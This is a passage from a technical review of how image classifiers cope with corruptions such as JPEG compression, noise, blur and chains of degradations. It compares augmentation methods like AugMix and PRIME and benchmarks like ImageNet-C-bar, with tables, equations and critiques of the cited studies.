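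Compression augmentation also works with other codecs, as long as the training and test images use the same one. Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, tested two conventional formats, BPG and WebP, and two codecs based on neural networks. They fine-tuned Swin-T, a smaller transformer, for 30 passes through the training data, with a separate network for each compression level. Before fine-tuning, the network correctly classified 81% of the original images, which took up 5.2 bits per pixel. BPG compression to 0.1 bits per pixel lowered accuracy to 59.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 73%.

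Janeiro's group also fine-tuned the original network on uncompressed images for the same number of passes. This did not improve its accuracy, so extra training is unlikely to explain the 13.5-point gain. The group concluded that most of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with compressed images, since the images evidently still contained enough information to identify the object. The remaining eight points could have been lost because compression destroyed detail or because fine-tuning was not fully effective.

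Janeiro and colleagues report no test in which a network trained on one codec classifies images from another, and Ehrlich's group left other codecs to future work. These studies therefore did not measure whether training on JPEG protects against WebP or BPG. Some protection could plausibly transfer between codecs that damage images in similar ways. JPEG training could help less against a neural codec, which may produce quite different errors.

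For blur and noise, the most relevant experiment is by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. They trained a separate network on each of the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, JPEG included, and tested it on the others. They used 100 ImageNet classes and two architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and kept half of each batch clean. They first divided each network's accuracy on a corruption by its clean accuracy. The gain from training is the increase in this ratio over an ordinary network. Write $G_{J\to N}$ for the gain on noise from training on JPEG, and likewise for the other combinations. The overlapping score for JPEG and noise is then

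$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G_{J\to N}}{G_{N\to N}} + \frac{G_{N\to J}}{G_{J\to J}}\right)\right\}$$

An overlap score of 1 means training on either corruption works as well as training on the other, and 0 means no overlap. Laugros and colleagues report that JPEG compression, pixelation, blurs and noises "significantly overlap", with similar results for the two architectures.

This is evidence of shared robustness, but it does not establish that JPEG training helps with noise. The score averages the two directions, and training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on JPEG images in both Ford's and Rusak's tests. Suppose noise training achieves 60% of the gain on JPEG images that JPEG training does, while JPEG training does nothing for noisy images. The score is (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3, the same as if each direction had achieved 30%. Even if JPEG training made the network worse on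 noise, the other direction could still keep the score positive. Laugros and colleagues publish only the combined scores, so the gain on blur or noise from JPEG training alone is unknown.

Training on JPEG-compressed images might improve accuracy on other kinds of corruption, because strong compression removes weak fine detail, which should push a network towards coarser structure. Yin's filter, which also removed fine detail, raised accuracy on noise and frosted glass but lowered it in fog, so JPEG training could lower accuracy in fog too. But JPEG keeps strong edges that the filter would have softened, and it adds block edges. A network might do well on compressed images by learning to ignore those block edges, which would not help with blur. These are inferences from how JPEG works, and deciding between them would require separate scores for a JPEG-trained network on each kind of corruption,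 like those that exist for Gaussian noise.

### Compression as preprocessing and as a trainable layer

Some research uses JPEG for purposes other than augmentation. In preprocessing, a developer compresses all images, both in training and in use, mainly to save storage. In *Deep Layers Beware*, Nayak and Friedland fine-tuned EfficientNet-B0 on original and compressed versions of six image collections. Compression reduced storage by 65 to 86%. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on four collections, falling from 91.8% to 91.7% on pictures of pets, for example. It fell much further on the two CIFAR collections, from 96.2% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 83% to 64% on CIFAR-100. Nayak and Friedland suggest that 32-by-32-pixel images, which are only four JPEG blocks wide, contain little that JPEG can safely discard.

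These results show that a network can learn from compressed images and recognise others compressed in the same way, but they do not cover corruptions that were missing from training. Nayak and Friedland ran one experiment to see whether JPEG would remove noise. They multiplied Gaussian noise by each pixel's value, so bright areas became noisier. The classifier scored 96% with clean images, 79% with noisy ones and 76% with noisy images that had gone through JPEG. Compression therefore did not work as a noise filter in this test. The comparison provides little evidence about augmentation, because the classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of noisy images.

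JPEG-DL, the main method in the paper by Salamah and colleagues, places a trainable version of JPEG in front of the classifier. The network learns the step sizes together with its own weights. There are 64 steps for brightness and 64 for colour, so the method adds only 128 adjustable numbers. Ordinary rounding would prevent this learning, because a tiny change in a step size usually leaves the rounded number the same and gives the training program no indication of which way to move. JPEG-DL therefore replaces rounding with a weighted average of the permitted levels:

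$$Q(z) = \frac{\sum_i iq\, e^{-\alpha(z-iq)^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha(z-iq)^2}}$$

Levels closer to z get more weight, and a larger α brings the result closer to ordinary rounding. For the coefficient of 37 with a step of 16, α = 0.01 gives 36.2, which is mostly a blend of 32 and 48, while α = 0.1 gives almost exactly 32.

The learned layer is meant to raise accuracy on ordinary images. Gains were small on ImageNet, where ResNet-18 rose from 69.75% to 70.13% and ResNet-34 from 73.31% to 73.54%. They were much larger on some small datasets, up to 20.9 points for a DenseNet-121 on a flower dataset. The same DenseNet gained at most one point from ordinary JPEG augmentation, so the learned layer does something that training on compressed images does not. The layer also stays in place after training, so every image the network classifies passes through it.

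Salamah and colleagues tested robustness only against adversarial attacks on CIFAR-100, where JPEG-DL raised accuracy by up to 15% under one attack and 6% under another. They report no results on blur, noise, fog or images from other codecs. Because JPEG-DL includes a trained compression layer, even good results on those corruptions would not show that an ordinary classifier fine-tuned on JPEG files can handle them.

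## New corruptions unlike those of the benchmark

Training on Gaussian noise helps most with corruptions that, like noise, damage fine detail. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked whether augmentations in general succeed because they resemble the test corruptions. If so, a method can score well on ImageNet-C without training on any of its fifteen test corruptions, because some of its training images happen to resemble the test images. The gain may disappear on corruptions that don't resemble the training images.

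Excluding the test corruptions from training by name does not remove the overlap between training and test images, as a small experiment on CIFAR-10 illustrates. The group trained networks on images altered by one simple type of operation, with several altered copies laid over one another, and tested them on motion blur. Although none of the operations was a blur, geometric operations clearly improved accuracy, while colour changes did not help. Shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look much like a blurred picture.

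### Measuring the distance

To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues used a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without any special augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$, from which the network computes its label. They represent a transform t, such as a particular rotation or blur, by the average change it makes to those numbers:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

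Averaging over the same 100 images for every transform makes each transform one point in a feature space. Two transforms are close together if they change the features in similar ways, even if they change the pixels quite differently.

The minimal sample distance is the distance from a corruption's average point to the nearest point in a large random sample A of augmentations. With $p_a$ for the distribution of augmentations and $p_c$ for that of the corruption, it is

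$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a\in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

The group sampled 100,000 augmentations for A and averaged each corruption over 100 random versions.

Comparing the average augmentation with the average corruption would be simpler but misleading. Suppose noise lies at the point (4, 0) and blur at (0, 4), and a developer adds noise to 10% of the training images and blurs the rest. The average augmentation is then at (0.4, 3.6). Its distance from noise is 5.1, only slightly less than the 5.7 it would be without any noisy images, even though Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that a network can learn a good deal from 10% noisy images. The minimal distance to noise, by contrast, is zero as long as the sample contains a noisy image.

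Mintun and colleagues ran this test in practice with impulse noise and motion blur. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. The minimum distance also suits general robustness, since a good augmentation should come close to many corruptions rather than centre on one.

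### How well distance predicts error

The group built 512 training schemes from every combination of nine operations. Five were geometric (two shears, two shifts and rotation), and four changed colours or brightness. The group trained a network with each scheme and compared distance with error on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which equal 1 when error always rises with distance.

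| Group | Correlation between distance and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, frosted glass 0.69 |
| Weather | fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | elastic distortion 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

The correlation is above 0.6 for twelve corruptions and weak for brightness, JPEG and pixelation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much between ordinary photographs that their features represent it poorly. They offer no explanation for the other two. The measure therefore gives little guidance on which augmentations protect against compression.

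A correlation does not prove that similarity causes the improvement. Combining more operations makes the images more varied, which tends to reduce the distance to every corruption, and variety might help for some other reason. But individual operations reduce the distance to some corruptions more than others. Schemes with solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, are much closer to impulse noise, which also adds stray bright pixels, but hardly any closer to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts has the opposite effect.

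The group tested the effect of similarity more directly by sampling 100,000 of AugMix's blended transforms and sorting them by distance from the benchmark's corruptions. Training only on the nearest transforms raised accuracy by about one point over ordinary AugMix, and training only on the farthest lowered it by about five. This is better evidence that similarity matters, because the two subsets were equal in size. The nearest transforms may still have been more varied than the farthest, since the sorting spread them evenly across the 75 corruption settings.

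### Building a dissimilar benchmark

Mintun and colleagues then built two new test sets, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar, from corruptions far from the original ones. They began with 30 image filters and noise patterns, each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable to a person. They considered only sets of ten corruptions on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on the original benchmark. Without this limit, choosing the most distant corruptions would probably have produced a harder test, because stronger distortions tend to be farther from the original ones.

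For each of 100,000 such sets, the researchers measured the distance from every new corruption to the nearest original one. They used the distance between averages because they were comparing corruptions with each other. The new benchmark contains the ten types that added most to the distance, at five severities each. The researchers settled on this procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed.

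Both sets include blue noise (very fine grain), brown noise (cloudy and coarse), checkerboards, sparkles and inverse sparkles. ImageNet-C-bar adds plasma noise, Perlin noise, two kinds of wave pattern and the distortion from light passing through rippling water. CIFAR-10-C-bar adds circular motion blur, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl distortion and chromatic aberration (the colour fringing a lens can produce).

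The next table gives average error rates in percent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 40-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through networks that reproduce pictures, after altering the networks' internal values. The generated noise comes from Rusak's adversarial noise training with 3×3 kernels.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
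|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Repainted images | 52.4 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| Generated noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | – | – |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | – | – |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | – | – |

Every augmentation method had a higher error on the new corruptions than on the benchmark's, although all still beat ordinary training. The increase ranged from 0.7 points for AutoAugment to 7.3 for patch noise and for DeepAugment with AugMix. AutoAugment's error rose the least on ImageNet partly because the method had reduced error the least on the original benchmark. Patch noise, generated noise and AugMix were within half a point on ImageNet-C, but more than four points apart on ImageNet-C-bar.

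On ImageNet, patch noise kept only 1.1 of its 8.8 points of improvement. The remaining gains came largely from blue noise, which Mintun and colleagues concede is conceptually similar to impulse noise, despite the large distance between the two. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, patch noise cut the error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, but its average error on the other nine corruptions was 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for ordinary training. AugMix averaged 16.7% on the same nine, so its improvement does not depend on blue noise.

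Generated noise transferred better than patch noise, but its advantage over ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar also came mostly from blue noise, and shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.6 without that corruption. It did better on both wave patterns and worse on brown noise, plasma noise and checkerboards. Its worse result on brown noise, which mostly affects coarse structure, fits the frequency tests by Yin and colleagues. The comparison does not include training with Gaussian noise over the whole image, so it does not show how Rusak's network trained at σ = 0.5 would have done.

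The new benchmark is not harder for every network. Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Three had lower errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one had the same error on both, and the fifth had an error 1.1 points higher on ImageNet-C-bar. This supports the view that the augmentation methods did worse on the new benchmark because its corruptions were unfamiliar.

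Chromatic aberration is a real lens fault, and training with patch noise raised the CIFAR-10 error on it from 42.9% to 59.5%. AugMix lowered the error from 42.9% to 19.2%. Many of the other new corruptions, such as checkerboards, are unlike anything a camera produces, and a developer might reasonably not care about them.

### AugMix and varied augmentation

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, developed what became the standard varied augmentation. It works as follows.

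1. The program makes three altered copies of a training image. For each copy it applies a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotation, shifting or posterisation.
2. It blends the three copies, using random weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. It blends the result with the original image, using another random weight m between 0 and 1.

The final image is

$$x_{\mathrm{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

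Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Blending allows many combinations of operations while keeping the result fairly close to the original. Training also includes a consistency loss, which penalises differing predictions for the original and two blended versions.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how much each part contributes, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains alone lowered it to 17.0%, adding the blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety that the random chains provide. On ImageNet-C, the full method reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. It also reduced the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

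The group removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations because they overlapped with the benchmark, and used no noise or blur. Yet the two largest gains on ImageNet-C were on contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66). Blending shifted copies of an image produces an effect similar to blur, and blending can also reduce contrast. For example, solarisation turns a bright pixel of value 0.8 into 0.2 and one of 0.9 into 0.1, so an equal blend with the original makes both 0.5 and removes the contrast between them. The method can therefore imitate an operation that the group removed, although it is an inference that this helps with low contrast.

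Variety widens coverage because adding transforms to a sample never increases a corruption's distance to the nearest one. The drawback seems small. In Mintun's experiment with sorted transforms, ordinary AugMix did only about a point worse than training on the most relevant transforms alone. But variety cannot help much with a corruption that none of the blends resembles. AugMix cut ResNet-50's error on blue noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but its error on plasma noise rose slightly, from 71.7% to 72.2%, and its error on inverse sparkles barely changed.

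Later methods use broader families of image changes. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaced AugMix's fixed operations with random filters, smooth warps and random colour mappings. Each family has settings for strength and smoothness, and the changes are as random as those settings allow. A ResNet-50 trained with PRIME averaged 55.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.3% for AugMix. Modas and colleagues interpret a similar improvement on 100 ImageNet classes as a sign that their changes cover a wider range of corruptions. But some of the random filters blur the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, so a higher score on the benchmark's blurs could again reflect similarity between the training changes and the test corruptions.

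### Stylised synthetic images

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, December 2025) reports 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which the group describes as state of the art. NoisyMix, the previous leader on a public ranking, had 92.78%. The method adds images from an image generator to the training set and gives some of the original and generated images the style of a painting. Generated images can have flawed textures, and the group hoped that replacing them would make the network learn from the shapes of objects. Training also included simple random image operations, erased patches and patches of random noise.

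Siedel and colleagues tested their network on dissimilar corruptions, using CIFAR-10-C-bar. Its accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 93.5% on the usual benchmark, so its error was nearly twice as high (11.6% against 6.5%). An ordinary network trained for a shorter time had an accuracy of 70.5% on the new corruptions and 71.6% on the usual benchmark. Most of the improvement therefore carried over, but accuracy on the usual benchmark overstates how well the network handles dissimilar corruptions.

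Their comparisons also show the effect of noise alone. The table gives the percent accuracy of networks trained with erased patches, with and without added noise. The group left out the types of noise used in the tests.

| Test | Without noise | With noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.9 | 85.0 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C-bar | 78.4 | 81.4 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.8 | 62.4 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C-bar | 52.3 | 55.9 | 3.6 |

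About a quarter of the gain from noise carried over to the dissimilar corruptions. On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, noise added only about 1.2 points on either test. The results are the best of three training runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance, but the gap on the CIFAR sets is much larger.

### Refined pathways

Yang and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, changes the network's filters instead of its training images. It works on pathways, the parts of a network that each compute one feature. Early in training, it passes clean images and corrupted copies through the network's first stage and looks for a set of pathways whose features stay similar between the two. It then keeps the more stable half and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or reordered copies of the filters it kept. These filters stay fixed until training ends.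 The group tested the method on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, but not on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives mCE before and after refinement.

| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| VGG19 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

The gain carried over fully for VGG19 and ConvNeXt-base but not for ResNet-50, and with AugMix, results on dissimilar corruptions got slightly worse. Refinement lowered mCE on ImageNet-C in all 28 combinations of network and training that the group reports for full ImageNet. On ImageNet-C-bar, it lowered mCE in 16 combinations, left it unchanged in two and raised it in ten. Refinement also usually reduced clean accuracy, for example from 75.7% to 74.5% for ResNet-50.

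Similarity may also contribute to the improvement here, because the corrupted copies used to select pathways have altered contrast and added noise, which resemble benchmark corruptions. But noise is not essential. With ResNet-18, selecting pathways with a general mixture of image operations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.7%, almost as much as selecting them with contrast changes and noise (34.9%).

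### What a high benchmark score shows

A high score on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C shows that a network handles the fifteen test corruptions well, and is a reason to expect good results on corruptions that change the network's features in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about other corruptions, especially if the network was trained on noise.

Mintun and colleagues propose splitting corruption types as machine learning splits other data, with some for training, some for choosing settings and a dissimilar group for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are too similar to the benchmark's fifteen to serve as that final group. Even a dissimilar group needs replacing as training data changes. Scores on the older benchmarks were levelling off near the top, so Li and colleagues designed six distortions to be unfamiliar even to networks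 trained on huge web collections. The new test was difficult for leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini.

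## Several corruptions in one image

A test image can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar corruptions. For example, when someone takes a photo at night and sends it from a phone, hand movement blurs the image, the sensor adds noise, and the messaging service then compresses the file. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C apply only one corruption to each image, so a good score on them does not show that a network can classify such a photo.

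If $D_k$ is the k-th corruption in such a compound degradation and $\theta_k$ its strength, the final image is

$$\tilde{x} = D_n(\cdots D_2(D_1(x;\theta_1);\theta_2)\cdots;\theta_n)$$

*GlobalForge* (2026), a study of programs that detect computer-generated images, alters each test image with one to five operators drawn at random from a pool of seven: JPEG compression, blur, resizing, Gaussian noise, brightness, contrast and saturation. The same operator can be drawn twice, because people who share images online often compress them repeatedly.

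### Why the order matters

For example, a brightness coefficient in a JPEG block has a value of 5, and noise adds 12 to it. JPEG divides the coefficient by the step size, rounds the result and multiplies it by the step size again. The table shows the final value for two step sizes.

| Step size | Noise, then JPEG | JPEG, then noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 + 12 = 17, stored as 1, restored as 16 | 5 rounds to 0, then 0 + 12 = 12 |
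| 80 | 17 rounds to 0 | 5 rounds to 0, then 0 + 12 = 12 |

If JPEG compression comes last, the small step keeps nearly all of the noise and rounds it to a permitted level, while the large step removes the noise along with the detail. If JPEG comes first, it removes the detail at either step size, and the noise is then added at full strength. A noise value of 12 is not unusual, since even the lightest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.08) shifts a brightness coefficient by an amount with a standard deviation of about 14, ignoring clipping.

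The order of blur and noise also matters. A blur that averages nine pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by three, so noise with σ = 0.18 drops to 0.06 if the blur comes second and stays at 0.18 if the blur comes first. In a camera, the lens and movement blur the light before the sensor adds noise, so the noise usually keeps its full strength. The order doesn't matter for some pairs, such as rotating an image by 90 degrees and inverting its colours.

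Because order matters, the number of possible tests grows quickly. ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types at five severities each, which gives 75 single conditions, 5,250 ordered pairs of different types (15 × 14 × 5 × 5) and 341,250 ordered triples. Running the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through every pair would take more than 260 million classifications. Developers cannot train on all these combinations, so it matters whether training on single corruptions is enough to handle them.

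### Noise followed by compression

The noise images in ImageNet-C are a widely used compound test, though they aren't called one. They are also lightly compressed, because the benchmark consists of JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested their Inception v3 networks both on these files and on images corrupted in memory, without that compression. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

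| Test images | Clean training | Gaussian-noise training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, in memory | 40.3 | 67.5 | +27.2 |
| Gaussian noise, JPEG files | 36.6 | 40.3 | +3.7 |
| Shot noise, in memory | 38.7 | 67.5 | +28.8 |
| Shot noise, JPEG files | 34.3 | 38.8 | +4.5 |
| Impulse noise, in memory | 38.0 | 66.4 | +28.4 |
| Impulse noise, JPEG files | 34.7 | 37.7 | +3.0 |

At the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57% on images corrupted in memory and 10% on the files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Averaged over the other corruptions, noise training raised accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% in memory and from 38.8% to 42.7% on the files. However, the in-memory averages also leave out motion blur, snow and frost.

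This is a direct test of Gaussian-only training on a compound degradation, noise followed by JPEG compression. The network did badly, even though it coped with noise alone and scored 63.6% on the benchmark's JPEG corruption, which is far stronger than the compression in the files.

Ford and colleagues attribute the drop from 57% to 10% entirely to compression artifacts, but for the files in general they say only that compression appears to be the cause. They have some reason for caution, because their clean-trained network also lost about six points on the lightest fog and the lightest contrast reduction when tested on the files instead of on images in memory. That is more than Ehrlich's or Reich's group measured for ResNet-50 under mild compression. Something else, perhaps a difference in image size, may have added to the gap.

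Training only on Gaussian noise can protect against noise followed by light compression, so it does not always lead to this failure. Rusak's Inception v3, trained this way, gained almost 20 points on the noise images in the same files.

ImageNet's photographs are already JPEGs, so ordinary noise augmentation adds noise after compression, whereas a camera that saves JPEGs compresses an image that is already noisy. If the camera's encoder shrinks the colour channels, it averages the colour noise over 2×2-pixel squares and turns fine grain into small blotches. Jang and colleagues found that training on one texture of noise helped mainly with that texture, so a network trained on fine grain might not recognise objects through blotches. This is an inference, and Rusak's result limits how far it can be taken. A developer could test it with little extra work by compressing the training images again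 after adding the noise.

CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because it was released as uncompressed arrays, so its noise tests involve noise alone. None of the studies cited in this section trained a network on JPEG alone, so they offer no comparison like Ford's for compression augmentation.

### From single corruptions to chains of six

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested more systematically how classifiers trained on single corruptions handle chains of them. They trained on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They tested on 160 chains of these corruptions, with no corruption repeated within a chain.

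| Corruptions in the chain | Possible orderings | Chains tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 360 | 30 |
| 5 | 720 | 30 |
| 6 | 720 | 30 |

The group repeated the experiment on three datasets: handwritten characters in 47 classes, CIFAR-10, and face photographs of 388 people. They used a different architecture for each, from a small convolutional network for the characters to Inception v3 for the faces.

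Networks trained on all seven kinds of image together came close to their clean accuracy on each corruption alone. They also scored far above chance on pairs of corruptions and fairly well on triples, though they had never seen two corruptions in one image. They rarely beat chance on images with five or six corruptions.

Some of the loss on long chains must come from the images, because each corruption can destroy information. Mason and colleagues did not train a network on the chains, which would have indicated the best achievable accuracy. The pairs are more revealing because rotation and colour inversion lose no information, so a network that could undo each one separately could in principle undo both. Yet ordinary training never reached the ceiling on any pair. For pairs of reversible corruptions, this means the network failed to combine two skills it already had.

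The group also tried two other ways of training. The first, contrastive training, encourages the network to give an image the same internal features under every corruption. For two corrupted versions of one image, with features $z_r$ and $z_s$, it adds the loss

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_r,z_s)/\tau)}{\sum_{z'} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_r,z')/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The constant τ, set to 0.15, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as the two versions of one image become more alike and as different images become less alike. Training with this loss improved accuracy on chains only slightly, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10.

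The modular method gives each corruption its own part of the network.

1. The group trains a network on clean images and then freezes its weights.
2. For each corruption, it inserts extra layers, called a module, and trains them to turn the features of a corrupted image back into those of the clean one.
3. It tries each possible position in the network for five passes through the data and keeps the position with the best accuracy on that corruption.
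4. To classify an image with several corruptions, it switches on all the matching modules, one after another.

The modular network had the highest average accuracy for every chain length on all three collections, except for pairs of corruptions on the face photographs, where contrastive training was marginally better. Mason and colleagues also measured how similar a network's features were across the single corruptions. On the handwritten characters, this similarity did not predict accuracy on chains for any of the three methods. A network can therefore produce similar features for a blurred image and a noisy one, yet misclassify an image that is both blurred and noisy.

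The modular method has large practical limits. Someone has to specify which corruptions an image contains, and the results varied considerably between training runs. The group ran each experiment with three random seeds and presented the one it considered most instructive. With another seed, the modular network did better on some CIFAR-10 chains but substantially worse on faces, mainly because training had placed the modules in different positions. Positions that worked equally well for single corruptions could perform very differently on chains.

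The group also trained a separate network to repair each type of corruption in the image itself, then applied these networks in sequence. This did poorly on images with two or three corruptions, largely because the result depended on the order of the repairs. On images with more corruptions, it often beat every other method, so those images still contained usable information that the other networks had not extracted.

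The six corruptions include neither Gaussian noise nor JPEG compression, and cameras do not normally produce two of them, the swirl and the inverted colours. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that success on single corruptions carries over fully to combinations, but it cannot show how much performance would drop on a grainy, compressed photograph.

### Training on pairs of corruptions

If training on single corruptions falls short, developers can train on combinations of them. Dai and Berleant (2021) did this in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, combining salt-and-pepper noise with Gaussian noise in both orders, and separately with rotation. They fine-tuned three networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a time and tested them on 69 sets of 500 images, one clean and 68 corrupted. The table gives the mean percent accuracy over all 69 test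 sets for the training sets without rotation.

| Training images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.3 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.6 | 82.0 | 89.8 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 89.4 | 82.3 | 90.7 |
| Gaussian, then salt-and-pepper | 89.8 | 82.2 | 91.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper, then Gaussian | 89.7 | 82.0 | 89.8 |

Dai and Berleant conclude that training on two corruptions improves robustness, based mainly on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a network's accuracy across the test sets divided by its mean. Including the rotated sets, it averaged 2.94% after clean training, 1.82% after training on one corruption and 1.42% after training on two. But mean accuracy was highest after clean training, at 88.3%, compared with 87.1% after training on one corruption and 87.4% after training on two. The lowest accuracy on any test set averaged about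 85% in all three cases.

Consistent accuracy is of little use if it is low. The ResNet-50 trained on salt-and-pepper and then Gaussian noise had the lowest variation in the study, 0.12%, but its mean accuracy was almost seven points below that of the version trained on clean images.

The scores are also oddly high. AlexNet trained on clean images never fell below 83%, whereas a ResNet trained on clean images by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues fell to about 25% on CIFAR-10 images with salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of their pixels. Dai and Berleant simply call their scores accuracy, but the numbers suggest that they may count ten yes-or-no decisions per image, one for each class. A wrong label would then still get eight of the ten decisions right, and pure guessing would score 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%. ResNet-50, their steadiest network, scored almost exactly 82% after noise training, so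 if this conjecture is correct, the network was doing no better than guessing.

The study includes networks trained on Gaussian noise alone, but it pools their scores over all the test sets, so it is unclear how such a network performs on the two-corruption images. The order of the training corruptions made almost no difference for AlexNet and ResNet-50, and a difference of 1.4 points for VGG-19. With 500 training images and such unusual scores, these results are weak evidence on whether order matters.

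### A vision-language model on realistic mixtures

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *SpaceDG*, with a much larger model and a different task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers questions about images, on nearly a million spatial questions about indoor scenes, such as how far the camera moved between two views or which of two objects is longer. They reconstructed each scene in three dimensions and rendered it with one of nine degradations, including motion blur, haze, low light and JPEG compression.

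The group also tested six mixtures of two or three degradations, modelled on real situations. "Night capture", for instance, combines low light, motion blur and low resolution, and "compressed portrait" combines defocus and JPEG. One degradation in each mixture has the benchmark's usual strength and the others are milder. Fine-tuning raised the average score on these mixtures from 37.0 to 62.4. The gain on individual mixtures ranged from 23.1 points for wet-lens images to 28.9 for hazy ones.

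According to Zhou and colleagues, each training question had at most one degradation, so the mixtures in the test were new to the fine-tuned model. It scored only 3.7 points lower on them than on single degradations, which is evidence against a general rule that training on single degradations fails on mixtures.

The effect of the degraded training images is much harder to determine, because the model was also learning the task. The group fine-tuned another copy on clean images with the same settings, but tested it only on clean images and images with a single degradation.

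| Fine-tuning | Clean images | Single degradations | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.1 | 37.0 |
| Clean images | 73.1 | 64.8 | not tested |
| Degraded images | 73.2 | 66.1 | 62.4 |

On single degradations, fine-tuning on clean images produced 22.7 of the 24.0 points of improvement. If the same holds for the mixtures, nearly all of the 25-point gain came from practice at spatial questions. The gap between clean images and mixtures is consistent with this, since it only shrank from 12.1 points before fine-tuning to 10.8 afterwards.

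Without any image, the untrained model scored 33.5 on the benchmark. It scored 31.5 on night capture and 32.5 on wet-lens images, which suggests that it was getting nothing useful from those pictures. Fine-tuning raised both scores above 55, so the pictures still contained a good deal of information.

The same study also tested transfer between single degradations. In four further runs, Zhou and colleagues left out one category at a time, such as JPEG and low resolution together, and tested the model on the degradations it had not seen. They stress that these models did far better than the model without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on clean images worked about as well, with both approaches averaging about 65 over the nine degradations. Compared with clean fine-tuning, training on the other degradations raised the score on JPEG images by 0.4 points and lowered it on low-resolution images by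 the same amount.

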